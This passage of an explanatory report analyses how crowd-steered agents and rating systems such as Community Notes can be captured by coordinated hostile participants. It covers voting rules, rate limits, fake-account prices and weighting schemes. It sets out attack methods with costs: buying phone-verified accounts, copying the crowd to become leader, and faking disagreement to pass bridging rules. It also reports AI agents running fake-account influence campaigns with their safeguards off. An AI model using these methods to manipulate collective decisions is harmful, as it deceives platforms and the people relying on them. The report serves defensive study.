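This score measures popularity, so members of a large hostile group raise each other's scores by choosing the same input. In the worked example, if everyone sends one input, the agreement figure is 0.591 for the people who choose E, 0.589 for those who choose A and 0.147 for those who choose D. If the split persisted, a member of the hostile group would become leader. The score would also be lower for an honest worker who had found a better route that nobody else was taking.

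Lasecki and colleagues found that workers could raise their scores without helping. The score determined part of a bonus of up to ten cents. Early versions of Legion displayed the input the crowd had chosen. Workers quickly learned to copy it, and the quality of the input fell. Later versions showed only whether Legion had last followed the worker or the crowd.

Copying is a problem for any rule that treats agreement as a sign of quality, because ten workers who repeat the last winning command provide no more information than one. It would also help attackers, because workers chasing the bonus would repeat a hostile command that had won once. A patient attacker could also copy the crowd until Legion made them leader, then send different commands.

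### CrowdChess

*CrowdChess* (Lessel, Vielhauer and Krüger, 2017) tested six methods of choosing moves for a small live-stream audience that played chess against a computer. Three of the methods were a plurality vote, a vote weighted by expertise and a vote weighted by conformity, meaning how often a player agreed with the others. The other three followed the player with the most expertise, the most conforming player or a player chosen at random. Twelve players sent moves by private message so that they wouldn't copy each other, and only each player's last suggestion in a turn counted. The players could also vote on which method to use.

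A strong chess program rated every suggestion, so the researchers could check how often each method would have picked the best one over the 31 turns. A plain plurality vote would have done so in 20 turns, and each of the two weighted votes in 22. Following the top expert would also have done so in 22 turns, and following a random player in 16. The weighted votes' two-turn lead over the plain vote is too small to show that they are better. None of the players considered themselves strong, so there was little expertise to give extra weight to.

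The players preferred the expertise-weighted vote, which was active for 17 turns. Nobody voted to let the top expert decide alone. Lessel and colleagues suggest that players either trusted the group more or didn't want to hand control to one person. One player admitted to changing methods when a different one would favour their own moves. Players can therefore use a vote on the rule to push for the outcome they want, as they did in Twitch Plays Pokémon.

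The study provides little evidence about hostile groups because only one player showed signs of trolling, with suggestions such as "randomize it". The expertise scores also came from a program that could already identify good moves, and an operator with such a program would have little need for a crowd to choose them.

### Why rules that make fake votes pointless barely respond to votes

An operator might look for a rule that gives nobody a reason to create fake accounts, instead of limiting the damage they do. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by casting extra votes under other identities. Plurality voting isn't false-name-proof, because an extra vote can break a tie. Drawing one vote at random isn't either, because in a large crowd a second vote almost doubles a person's chance that their vote is drawn.

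Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every rule that has this property under four assumptions:

- Voters rank the options, and they may hold any ranking.
- Extra votes are free, and the rule can't tell who cast which vote.
- The rule is neutral, meaning that it treats all options alike.
- Nobody ever does better by not voting.

All these rules take the same form. With some fixed probability, the rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every vote ranks the same one higher, that option wins. If not, a fair coin flip decides between the two.

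Suppose the 1,000 honest participants all rank the five options in the same order, with A first. Only four of the ten possible pairs include A, so A wins at most 40% of the time even though everyone prefers it. If one hostile person submits the reverse ranking, participants disagree about every pair, and each option wins 20% of the time. Adding fake accounts would do no further damage, because every pair is already disputed.

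The reason is easiest to see with two options. If a second, identical vote for A made A more likely to win, a lone supporter of A would gain by voting twice. If it made A less likely to win, the second of two supporters would do better not to vote. The extra vote must therefore change nothing, so the rule can depend only on which opinions are present, not on how many people hold them. When both sides have at least one supporter, a neutral rule has to treat them equally.

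Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, reach a similar result under a weaker condition, in which any extra votes a person casts must be exact copies of their own. Even then, no deterministic neutral rule satisfies the requirements.

Neutrality is the obvious assumption to drop. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe earlier work on crowds that choose a set of items, where each voter's opinion of an item doesn't depend on which others the crowd chooses. In that case, some rules are false-name-proof and also give voters no reason to lie. But under these rules, each item needs either a single vote or everyone's vote to get in, so any one person can either force it through or veto it.

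A supermajority rule also abandons neutrality by favouring the status quo. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) points out that this avoids the earlier negative results. However, it does so because the rule has a different goal. Extra votes still help whoever casts them, and the rule guarantees a tolerable outcome only while fake voters stay below a third.

### What changes when extra votes cost something

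The other assumption to question is that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer, in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let everyone cast one free vote and pay a cost *c* for each extra one. They measure *c* as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. For two options, the best false-name-proof rule picks a unanimous choice for certain. Otherwise, if A leads, its chance of winning is

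1/2 + *c* × (votes for A − votes for B), up to a maximum of 1.

One more vote for A raises its chance of winning by at most *c*, and the vote also costs *c*, so buying it brings no gain. An option that leads by at least 1/(2*c*) votes is certain to win. If *c* is 0.01, that lead is 50 votes. A smaller lead is unlikely in a large crowd, so the chance that the rule picks the true majority's choice approaches 100% as the crowd grows.

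In the worked example, 1,000 honest people want A and 401 hostile people want E, so A leads by 599 votes. A is certain to win if each extra vote costs at least 0.083% of the value of winning. If fake accounts cost ten cents each, this holds as long as winning is worth no more than about $120 to any one person. If it were worth $1,000, *c*, the cost of an extra vote as a fraction of the value of winning, would be 0.0001, and the rule could give A only a 56% chance.

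This protection depends on each person paying for their own extra votes. If 1,000 supporters of A share the cost of one more vote, each pays only a thousandth of it but gets the full benefit. Wagman and Conitzer therefore derive a second rule that gives groups no reason to do this. When A leads, each further vote for A raises its chance of winning by *c* divided by the number of votes it already has. With *c* at 0.15, a majority of 1,000 to 401 would give A a 64% chance of winning, whereas A would be certain to win under the first rule. With *c* at 0.01, the chance would be 51%.

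A planned raid is much closer to this second case, especially if its members pool money for accounts. People in a pile-on may never agree to share costs, but someone enjoying a prank may pay more than the result seems worth. Neither rule covers a typical menu of commands. Wagman and Conitzer found a best rule for three options in a slightly restricted setting, but not for four or more.

### From one vote to thousands a day

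The thresholds for plurality and the median apply separately to each decision in a long series. Attackers can choose when to act, so a rule that is safe on average may fail when the honest participants are divided. With a vote every five seconds, attackers get thousands of chances a day.

The favorable result for costly votes mostly doesn't hold for such a series of votes. Someone who buys an account for ten cents can use it in every vote that day, so each vote costs about $0.000006. The result would hold only if each extra vote cost money, as each message did in Freysa, and not just each extra account.

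A supermajority rule is useful only if doing nothing is safe. *Pokémon Red* waits for input between most commands, but a moving robot may need to turn immediately. Doing nothing may also be what the attackers want. The "start9" protesters wanted to keep the character standing still, and under a two-thirds rule they could have done so with only a third of the inputs.

Voting theorists also usually assume that people vote honestly, and study whether the result reflects their preferences. A voting rule that better reflected preferences would not have helped Aleta and Moreno's simulated players at the ledge, because they all agreed on outdated commands.

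Conitzer's negative result still applies to any single vote that meets his assumptions. But it covers only rules that depend on the current votes and not on who cast them. An agent that takes thousands of commands a day can record what each account has sent, and the result doesn't cover rules that use this record.

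## Rate limits, fees and identity checks

An operator who records what each account sends can also limit how much it sends. A rate limit may apply to each account, each network address or the whole system. Rate limits work well against one person with a script, but much less well against a large crowd in which each person sends one message.

### Token buckets

Many rate limits use a token bucket. The tokens are permits to send messages, unrelated to the pieces of words that a language model predicts. Each account's bucket holds up to a fixed number of tokens, and each message uses one. The software adds tokens at a steady rate until the bucket is full, and rejects messages from an account whose bucket is empty.

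Suppose a bucket holds five tokens and gains one every ten seconds. An account that has been quiet for a while can send five messages in a burst, then one every ten seconds, for a maximum of 5 + 360 = 365 messages in an hour. A script that sends ten messages a second would attempt 36,000 in that time, so the limit blocks about 99% of them.

A thousand people who each send one message never reach this limit. Even 50 accounts could have sustained the "start9" protest's 300 messages a minute without exceeding it.

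Patient senders also stay under the limit. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a small German wiki between May and June 2026. Spread evenly over two months, those edits would come about once every six minutes, a rate that even a single bucket of this size would allow.

In a text channel, where one message may be enough for an attack to succeed, a rate limit only delays the attacker. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker needs about 350 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. At a limit of ten messages a day, one account can send that many in five weeks, and 35 accounts can send them in a day.

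A limit on each network address catches someone who runs many accounts from one computer. But thousands of customers of a mobile network may share a few addresses, so a strict limit also blocks honest people. Attackers can get around the limit with proxies, which forward their traffic from other addresses. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Iranian network that used only American and Canadian addresses. The fake-account vendors that the University of Cambridge studied get around limits by routing traffic through mobile networks, where blocking an address risks blocking the honest customers who share it.

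### When everyone shares one limit

A rate limit on the whole system protects the operator's budget and prevents overload, but attackers can use it to shut other people out. Suppose an agent accepts 100 messages a minute and 80 honest people send one each. All 80 get through. If attackers add 720 messages and the software picks 100 of the 800 at random, about ten honest messages get through. If the software takes messages in order of arrival, a fast script can fill the quota in the first second of every minute.

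The operator can improve on this by accepting one message from every account before accepting a second from any. If the 720 messages come from 20 accounts, all 80 honest people get through again. If they come from 720 accounts, the number of honest people who get through falls back to ten. At ten cents each, those accounts cost the attackers $72.

Software can use up shared capacity even when nobody intends harm. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that heavy traffic from AI agents "may have contributed" to a partial outage of one of its services in May. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation believes OpenAI ran the agents.

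### Slow mode and follower-only chat

Streaming platforms already offer simple versions of these limits. On Twitch, slow mode makes each viewer wait a set number of seconds between messages. Followers-only mode restricts the chat to people who follow the channel, and the streamer can also set a minimum time they must have followed it. Following is free and adds only a click, but a minimum time keeps out people who come because they have just heard about a raid.

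Seering, Kraut and Dabbish found that restrictive chat modes on Twitch discouraged spam, while bans discouraged a wider range of behaviour. They studied conversation, however, and in a vote slow mode can help a coordinated minority win. For example, a bot might count votes every five seconds while slow mode limits each viewer to one message every 30 seconds. If 600 honest viewers spread their votes evenly, about 100 votes fall in each window. A group of 101 attackers who all vote in the same window will win it, even if the honest viewers all agree. The attackers can do this in one window out of six. Without slow mode, they would lose 600 to 101 if everyone voted in every window.

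For votes, a limit of one per account in each window is therefore safer than a fixed waiting time. YouTube polls work similarly. According to YouTube's *Learn about Live Chat*, a poll has two to four options and nobody can change a vote after casting it. YouTube also leaves likely spam out of its "Top chat" view, though viewers can switch to a view that shows everything. Hiding spam from viewers may slow down copying, even if a bot still reads the spam.

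### The cost of capture

Limits per account are only as strong as the price of another account. If an attacker needs *n* working accounts, each account costs *a* to buy, a share *s* of them work, and each working account pays *f* in fees, then

cost of capture = *n* × (*a*/*s* + *f*).

Someone attacking for money will go ahead if this is less than the value of control multiplied by the chance of success.

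The best public data on prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the study behind the index, tracks the daily price of phone verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. It found average prices of $3.24 for Australian numbers, $0.10 for British ones and $0.08 for Russian ones over the year to July 2025, in addition to the averages of $0.10 on X and Instagram and $4.93 for Japanese numbers.

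In the earlier example of a plurality vote, a hostile group needed 401 inputs to beat 1,000 divided honest participants and 1,001 to beat united ones. The table shows what that many accounts would cost.

| What each hostile account needs | 401 accounts | 1,001 accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| A phone check at $0.10 | $40 | $100 |
| The same, but only 21% of purchases work | $191 | $477 |
| A phone check at $4.93 | $1,977 | $4,935 |
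| A phone check at $0.10 and a $5 subscription | $2,045 | $5,105 |

The 21% is the lower of the two success rates in the Cambridge researchers' test. The row assumes the vendor gives no refunds.

One person could afford to spend $40 on a prank, but $2,000 would probably deter most pranksters. Neither amount would deter someone who expected to win a $47,000 pot. An operator whose audience lives in one country could accept only that country's phone numbers, but this restriction helps far more in Japan than in Britain.

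Demand and the law also affect the price of fake accounts. In the 30 days before national elections, the price rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a phone number comes from. The researchers found no rise on Facebook or Instagram, where buyers can use an account from any country. In April 2025 Britain became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that supply these numbers.

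The attacker may be able to buy comments instead of accounts. An earlier study that the Cambridge team cites found that 200 fake comments on a typical social media post cost about $10. At that rate, 401 comments would cost about $20.

The operator can raise the attacker's costs by removing hostile accounts quickly. If 401 ten-cent accounts last for one vote instead of a whole day, each vote costs the attacker $40 instead of a fraction of a cent. In a text channel, an attacker who needs 350 attempts can make them all from one ten-cent account if nobody intervenes, but needs about $35 worth of accounts if the operator closes each one after a failed attack.

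A charge for every input is harder to spread over many votes. At one cent per vote, 401 accounts would pay $4.01 for each decision, or about $69,000 to control an agent for a day with a vote every five seconds. But an honest viewer who voted every time would pay $173 that day, so such a charge suits agents that make only a few decisions. A subscription costs keen participants less, but once it is paid, every further input is free, as with X's paywall for Grok's image requests. The operator also has to keep the fees out of any prize, because Freysa's rising fee made each attempt more expensive but also added to the pot, which made it more attractive.

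### What identity checks can do

An operator would not have to rely on prices if it could tell which accounts belonged to the same person. Douceur showed that this requires a trusted authority, except under what he calls "extreme and unrealistic assumptions". Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem, because if each newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, three hostile members can admit as many fake accounts as they like.

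The authority must ensure that each person gets only one identity, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for doing this. About half of the papers the survey reviews either recommend certification or describe the problem without solving it.

In practice, operators use signs that an account probably belongs to a separate person, such as its age. A minimum age of a week would keep out anyone who opens an account to join a raid that day, but not people with existing accounts. Influence campaigns plan for such rules. Meta found a Russian network that had created pages months in advance, posted real news on them to look authentic, and renamed them all just before its campaign. Cyber Security News reports an analysis of X accounts that found Russian and Chinese influence operators reusing old accounts, posting about half as often as they used to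 and imitating human sleep patterns. These tactics get them past checks on both age and rate.

Phone checks and subscriptions make each identity cost money, but they do not show that a different person is behind each one. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so a vendor can recover the card's cost many times over. Platforms have learned to block many of the virtual numbers that internet services issue in bulk, but numbers from physical SIM cards are much harder to distinguish from those of ordinary customers.

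A personhood credential would come closer to what Douceur's result requires. It is a digital certificate that lets someone prove they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, perhaps a government, checks the person and gives them one credential, which they keep on their phone. When they join a site, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential and produces a pseudonym for that site. The same credential always produces the same pseudonym there, so the site can refuse a second account. Each site receives a different pseudonym, so sites can't combine their records to track the person.

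Identity checks can hold each person to one account only if the credential issuer is careful. If a site accepts credentials from three issuers that don't compare records, one person may be able to open three accounts.

### Privacy, exclusion and paid participants

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that proof of being human is "no panacea". Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks put privacy at risk, and attackers can take over accounts that have passed a check. Real-name rules also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Schroeder and colleagues still consider stronger identity signals among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously, rechecking them periodically and charging symbolic subscription fees.

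Weaker checks exclude people too. A minimum account age shuts out genuine newcomers, and a subscription shuts out people who can't pay. Japan's photo ID rules for SIM cards help make fake accounts expensive, but they apply to every buyer. These burdens may be acceptable for an agent that handles money, but they are hard to justify for one that moves a game character.

Even a perfect identity check can't stop someone from recruiting real people. Meta traced one network to freelancers who were probably working for Russian clients, which hid the campaign's origin. If 401 people would each cast a vote for a dollar, the attack would cost $401, ten times as much as using the cheapest fake accounts but still not very much. A popular streamer may not have to pay anyone. When Destiny tried to get the Pokémon crowd's best creatures deleted, he asked his viewers for help, and they would have passed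 an identity check because they were all different people.

### Crowds of AI-run accounts

The prices above leave out the labour of operating hundreds of accounts without making them look alike. AI agents can now do at least some of this work. A New York Times investigation, carried in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), found that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used hundreds of agents to open fake accounts, fill them with political posts and coordinate their messages. The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download, usually with the safeguards switched off. People familiar with the campaigns called them crude.

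The newspaper reports that nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts. Meta's report describes what appears to be the same campaign, with about 79,400 followers but only 35 accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta says that some of the content was AI-generated, but it does not say that agents ran the accounts.

The Israeli firm IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to AI agents, but only about 1,000 were operational, its co-founder says in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*. At that rate, accounts priced at ten cents each would cost a dollar per working account. He describes the project as defensive research, while US officials describe it as an influence campaign. The co-founder says the agents' comments did not attract much engagement.

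Meta also removed 1,259 accounts from another Israeli operation, which probably worked for paying clients. Some of these accounts automatically posted AI-written comments that fitted the discussion, to make the operation's main pages look popular. If all 1,259 had voted the same way in a poll, they could have outvoted 1,000 honest participants who agreed with each other. Larger networks exist, although AI may not run them. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that X found 200,000 fake accounts in August 2026, more than the peak audience of Twitch Plays Pokémon.

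These campaigns tried to influence people, and DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is unclear whether such efforts change public opinion. An attack on an agent could be easier, because fake voters only have to be counted and don't need to persuade anyone. IntelEye's poor results with human readers are therefore weak evidence of how 1,000 working accounts would do against an agent.

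AI-run accounts may also need very little planning. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 AI agents, ten of which were told to promote a candidate and a hashtag. The ten knew only their goal in one version, also knew their teammates in a second, and held regular strategy discussions as well in a third. They coordinated nearly as closely in the second version as in the third. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) reports consistent results with 500 agents. If real agents behave the same way, an operator who watches outside forums for signs of a raid may find none. But the ordinary users in the simulation were also AI agents, so it can't show how people would respond.

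It's less clear how well platforms can detect such accounts. Every network in Meta's report used some generative AI, but Meta still found them through their behaviour, technical traces and links to each other. Detection can therefore work, but Meta can't count the networks it missed. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites an experiment in which detectors trained on older bots became less accurate against a simulated network of AI-run ones. Grimme (*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, 2026) had more success by looking for patterns across many messages, users and topics instead of judging each message separately. An operator whose agent acts every five seconds would have to find such patterns very quickly, and one-word commands contain little text to examine.

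The more alarming claims are still forecasts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) predict that one operator could run thousands of personas that remember past conversations, adapt to people's reactions and test messages far faster than humans can. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to work together first, with people providing strategy, local knowledge and access to platforms, and AI providing volume and translation.

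AI weakens some of these defences much more than others. An agent can keep an account below a rate limit and make it look regularly used for months, with little human work. But it still has to pay any fee and provide a phone number for each account if the platform asks for one. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, calls the dependence on phone numbers and SIM hardware a "choke point", though it is a weak constraint when a number costs ten cents.

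## Weighting participants by their record and independence

An operator can also let every account take part but give some of them less say. Weighting means counting some participants' inputs more than others'. If participant *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, then

score of an option = sum of *w*ᵢ over everyone who chose it,

and the option with the highest score wins. In a plain plurality vote, every weight is 1.

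An operator might give more weight to participants whose past inputs agreed with the crowd's, or proved right when checked against a known result. It might also give more weight to participants who act independently of others, because their input adds information.

If the operator knows how often each person is right, it can calculate the best weights. Suppose there are two options, equally likely to be right, and voters make mistakes independently. Someone who is right with probability *p* should then get a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0.41 for someone right 60% of the time and 2.20 for someone right 90% of the time. If five people of the first kind vote "left" and one of the second kind votes "right", "right" wins by 2.20 to 2.03. If the five had copied each other, their votes should together get a weight of only 0.41.

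### Haque's troll detector

Live chats seldom provide known results, so early systems, such as Legion, mostly scored participants by their agreement with the crowd. Haque took a similar approach in a 2014 university course project that tried to identify trolls in Twitch Plays Pokémon. He collected about 38 million messages from about a million users over 73 days.

His program divided time into stretches of 20 seconds, which he calls contexts, and counted the commands in each. The context matters because a command that is usually harmful can sometimes be necessary. Players have to open the menu to cut down a bush, for example. The program then described each player by ten features:

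- the shares of their commands that were among the one, two or three most popular in the context (three features)
- the shares that were among the one, two or three least popular (three features)
- the share of their messages that were not commands
- the share of their commands that they sent in anarchy mode
- the share of their commands that were "start"
- the share of their votes on the mode that were for anarchy.

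Each player's ten numbers define a point in ten-dimensional space, and the anomaly score measures how far that point is from other players' points. One version used the distance to the player's fifth-nearest neighbour, and another used the distance to the centre of all the points. Haque rescaled the distances from 0 to 100 and labelled anyone above 40 a troll. In a random sample of 10,000 players, the second version flagged 107, and he estimated that about 1% of all users were trolls.

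Nobody had labelled the players beforehand, so Haque could not test the program's accuracy. It correctly classified a few accounts that he ran himself, but he knew what the program measured. The 1% estimate also depends on the cut-off of 40, which he chose after seeing how the scores were distributed.

Six of the ten features measure agreement with the crowd, so the program would tend to flag well-informed dissenters too. For example, a player who allowed for the video lag would press "up" while everyone else was still pressing "right". That would count as one of the least popular commands, even if it was the only useful one. The program also can't detect when disruption is useful, as it was when griefers sometimes freed the simulated Pokémon character from a loop.

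The first version may miss trolls who behave alike. If six accounts in the sample have identical records, each one's fifth-nearest neighbour is at distance zero, so all six look normal. The method is therefore better at finding eccentric individuals than coordinated groups.

### The Crowdsourcing Controller

Lesniak and Maistro (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Controller*, used agreement to weight players instead of labelling them. Their players jointly controlled a dinosaur that had to jump over or duck under obstacles. Everyone started with a weight of 1. After each decision, players who had chosen an unpopular input lost

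0.05 × (votes for the most popular input) / (votes for their own input),

and the system shared the lost weight among those who had made popular choices. If eight players choose "jump" and two choose "duck", each of the two loses 0.2. After five such decisions, their votes count for nothing. Weights could fall as low as −0.5, at which point a player's vote counted against whatever they chose.

In a test with 14 simulated players of varying skill, the average game score was 852 with these weights and 474 with a plain majority vote. With nine university students, the averages were 255 and 194. The students were similarly skilled, and Lesniak and Maistro suggest that the weights may have helped mainly by letting a few influential players trigger a jump sooner.

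The simulation also shows how insiders can become entrenched. The best player ended up with the weight of seven ordinary players and needed only one good ally to outvote the other twelve. That was useful because this player never made a mistake, but the system could not verify this, since its only evidence was that the player had agreed with the majority.

Nobody attacked the Controller in these tests. In the earlier example of 401 hostile inputs against 1,000 honest ones split 400/300/200/100, its formula would help the attackers. The hostile option and the leading honest one would both count as popular, so their supporters would take weight from the other 600 honest people. If the votes stayed the same for five decisions, the hostile group's share of total weight would rise from 28.6% to about 39%.

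### Learning which users to trust

Participants can also do longer-term harm when an agent learns from them. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to separate helpful users from trolls. In its benchmark, SafetyMix, a model learned from messages that users had labelled safe or unsafe. Each training set had about 200 messages, roughly ten per user. Half the users were simulated trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main test.

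To find suspicious labels, Ju and colleagues trained a model on part of the data and compared its predictions with users' labels on the rest. They then removed individual labels that didn't match the predictions, all labels from users whose labels failed to match too often, or both. The table shows how often the final model made mistakes on clean test data. The last column covers trolls who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe.

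| What the filter removed | Trolls who reversed most labels | Trolls who marked unsafe messages as safe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 12% | 28% |
| All the wrong labels, with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

A user's record helped against the first kind of troll because people who gave one wrong label usually gave others. But banning users outright also discarded their good labels, so the best filter combined both methods. Against the second kind of troll, every filter in the table made the model worse than no filter. The model had no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so it couldn't identify which users were lying.

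The first result also depends on most labels being correct. When half of the users reverse 80% of their labels, 40% of all labels are wrong. If more than half were wrong, the model would tend to learn the reversed labels and treat the honest users as suspicious.

Testing participants on questions with known answers avoids this circularity. Ju and colleagues did this when they hired people to judge real conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. They hid a conversation with a known answer among each worker's tasks and discarded everything from workers who got it wrong. An operator could similarly mix test decisions into an agent's work, as long as participants can't recognise them. An attacker who could would be able to answer the tests correctly and misbehave the rest of the time.

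### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes on X is the largest public test of weighting by viewpoint. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, others rate the notes, and a program selects which notes to show. Since 2025, contributors have also been able to submit AI-written notes, so the raters partly determine what AI systems can publish on X.

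The program uses a bridging rule, which rewards support from people who usually disagree with each other. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the equation for the rating that user *u* is expected to give note *n*:

expected rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, *i*ᵤ is the rater's generosity, and *i*ₙ is the note's general helpfulness. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political orientation. The program estimates these five values from the ratings. It shows a note only if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, the note's viewpoint is not too extreme, and the note passes further checks.

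For a single note, this amounts to fitting a straight line to the ratings, with raters' viewpoints on the horizontal axis. The slope is *f*ₙ, and *i*ₙ is the line's height at a neutral viewpoint after subtracting *μ* + *i*ᵤ. Suppose *μ* + *i*ᵤ is 0.2 for everyone. If 90 raters at viewpoint +0.5 find a note helpful and ten at −0.5 don't, *i*ₙ is 0.3 and the note fails despite 90% support. If 80% of the raters on each side find it helpful, *i*ₙ is 0.6 and it passes.

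This example leaves out the program's penalty on high scores, which works like adding about nine ratings of zero to each note, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). By Laprevotte's formula, a note that would eventually score 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one that would score 0.5 needs 36. The penalty makes it harder for a handful of accounts to publish a note, but it also delays good notes. X publishes only about one in ten notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

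Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once it has stronger support, on eight measures, than several notes X has already published, and could withstand one more hostile rating. On 857,256 notes from late 2025 and 2026, this rule would have led to 35,945 additional notes being published. Notes that X also published would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier. But each published note can become a precedent, so an attacker who got several bad notes through might make it easier to publish more bad ones.

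### Manufacturing agreement

A group can defeat a bridging rule by pretending to disagree. Its accounts first rate ordinary notes in ways that place them at different points on the scale, then all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, simulated this attack with real data. With fewer than ten ratings, they could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold if accounts could take any position on the scale. The figure was 7.0% if accounts stayed within the narrower range that the simulated accounts had reached.

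They estimate the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for ten phone plans. The estimate covers only the central equation and leaves out the ratings other people would add once the note appeared. X has other safeguards, but one of them, a minimum number of helpful ratings from each side, hardly hinders a group that already has accounts on both sides.

X added a better defence before the study came out. The defence recalculates a note's score using only the ratings X requested from a sample of contributors, and blocks the note if the new score differs too much from the original. Attackers can no longer rely on choosing which notes to rate. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts, which would cost about $3,000.

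Suppressing notes may take a larger group. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested X's published code on simulated ratings. The code removes raters whose judgments match the final outcomes less than two-thirds of the time. This worked until about 12% of raters were marking down every helpful note. The hostile raters then changed so many outcomes that the filter no longer removed them, and no helpful notes got through. A group that targeted only one side's notes needed about 20% of raters to suppress them all. When honest raters were polarised and selective about which notes they rated, as little as 5% could suppress most of them.

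The raters were simulated, so the exact thresholds may not apply to X. But any filter that evaluates people by outcomes they helped decide is circular and can fail in this way.

### Discounting linked accounts

Software can also look for accounts that vote alike too often and reduce their combined weight. If *n* accounts have an average correlation of *c* between their votes, a standard statistical formula treats them as

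*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.5, 401 hostile accounts would count as about two people. But 400 honest people with a correlation of just 0.01 would count as only 80. Honest people often agree because they share a viewpoint or because the right answer is obvious, so the software should look for agreement that these reasons don't explain.

X takes a similar approach, treating coordinated ratings as if they all came from one user, according to Social Media Today. X itself goes further, saying that such ratings don't help a note get published at all. Selvam and colleagues consider this the safeguard best suited to countering their attack, because accounts that keep supporting the same notes become easier to spot. X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, which limits how often a group can reuse its accounts. But a group that attacks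 only once leaves much less evidence of coordination.

### Which raters deserve more weight

The Community Notes equation adjusts for raters' viewpoints but otherwise gives them equal influence. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) multiplies the note's helpfulness in that equation by a number for each rater. The number is high if the rater's past judgments, after adjusting for viewpoint, matched the notes' estimated quality. In tests on 45 million ratings from 2024, this method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy.

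The new method was only a partial defence against coordinated attacks. When groups of established raters marked down good notes from the other side, it reduced the damage by 8% to 39%, depending on the size of the groups. Its weights vary little, from 0.48 times the standard influence for a rater at the bottom 1% mark to 1.45 times for one at the top 1% mark. Entrenched insiders are therefore much less of a problem than in the Crowdsourcing Controller, but hostile raters with good records keep most of their influence.

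*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues against rewarding agreement at all. In September 2022, the platform began to base the right to write notes on whether a contributor's ratings matched the final outcomes. Afterwards, the share of raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Minority raters also moved away from controversial notes, whose share of their ratings fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

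Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. Their interpretation fits the incentive, and workers had copied the crowd in Legion for a similar reason. But the platform also relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, and Musk bought the company that October, so the rule may not explain the whole change.

They propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings the equation predicts well, so that a steady dissenter keeps their influence. In their tests, this reduced the average prediction error by 5.7%. Goyal and colleagues had rejected similar weights because committed partisans are among the easiest raters to predict. In their data, such weights rose sharply with the strength of a rater's political leaning. This is a serious objection, since predicting ratings better doesn't necessarily identify better notes. But Goyal and colleagues' own method still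 measures quality by what other raters think, so someone who is right before everyone else would lose influence under it.

### Newcomers and accounts that turn hostile

Every weighting system needs a rule for people who have no record. If newcomers get full weight, an attacker can abandon an account with a bad record and buy another, but if they get none, honest newcomers have no say. Meta's *Community Notes*, a guide to its version of the system, says that contributors must submit ten ratings before their ratings count. Ten ratings take less than two minutes at the ten seconds per rating that Selvam and colleagues assume. The same rule would have excluded much of the Pokémon crowd, since 46% of the players at the ledge sent only one or two commands there.

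Community Notes initially assigns newcomers a neutral viewpoint. Goyal and colleagues point out that this can give newcomers unusual influence, because a neutral rater's support can't be attributed to political agreement.

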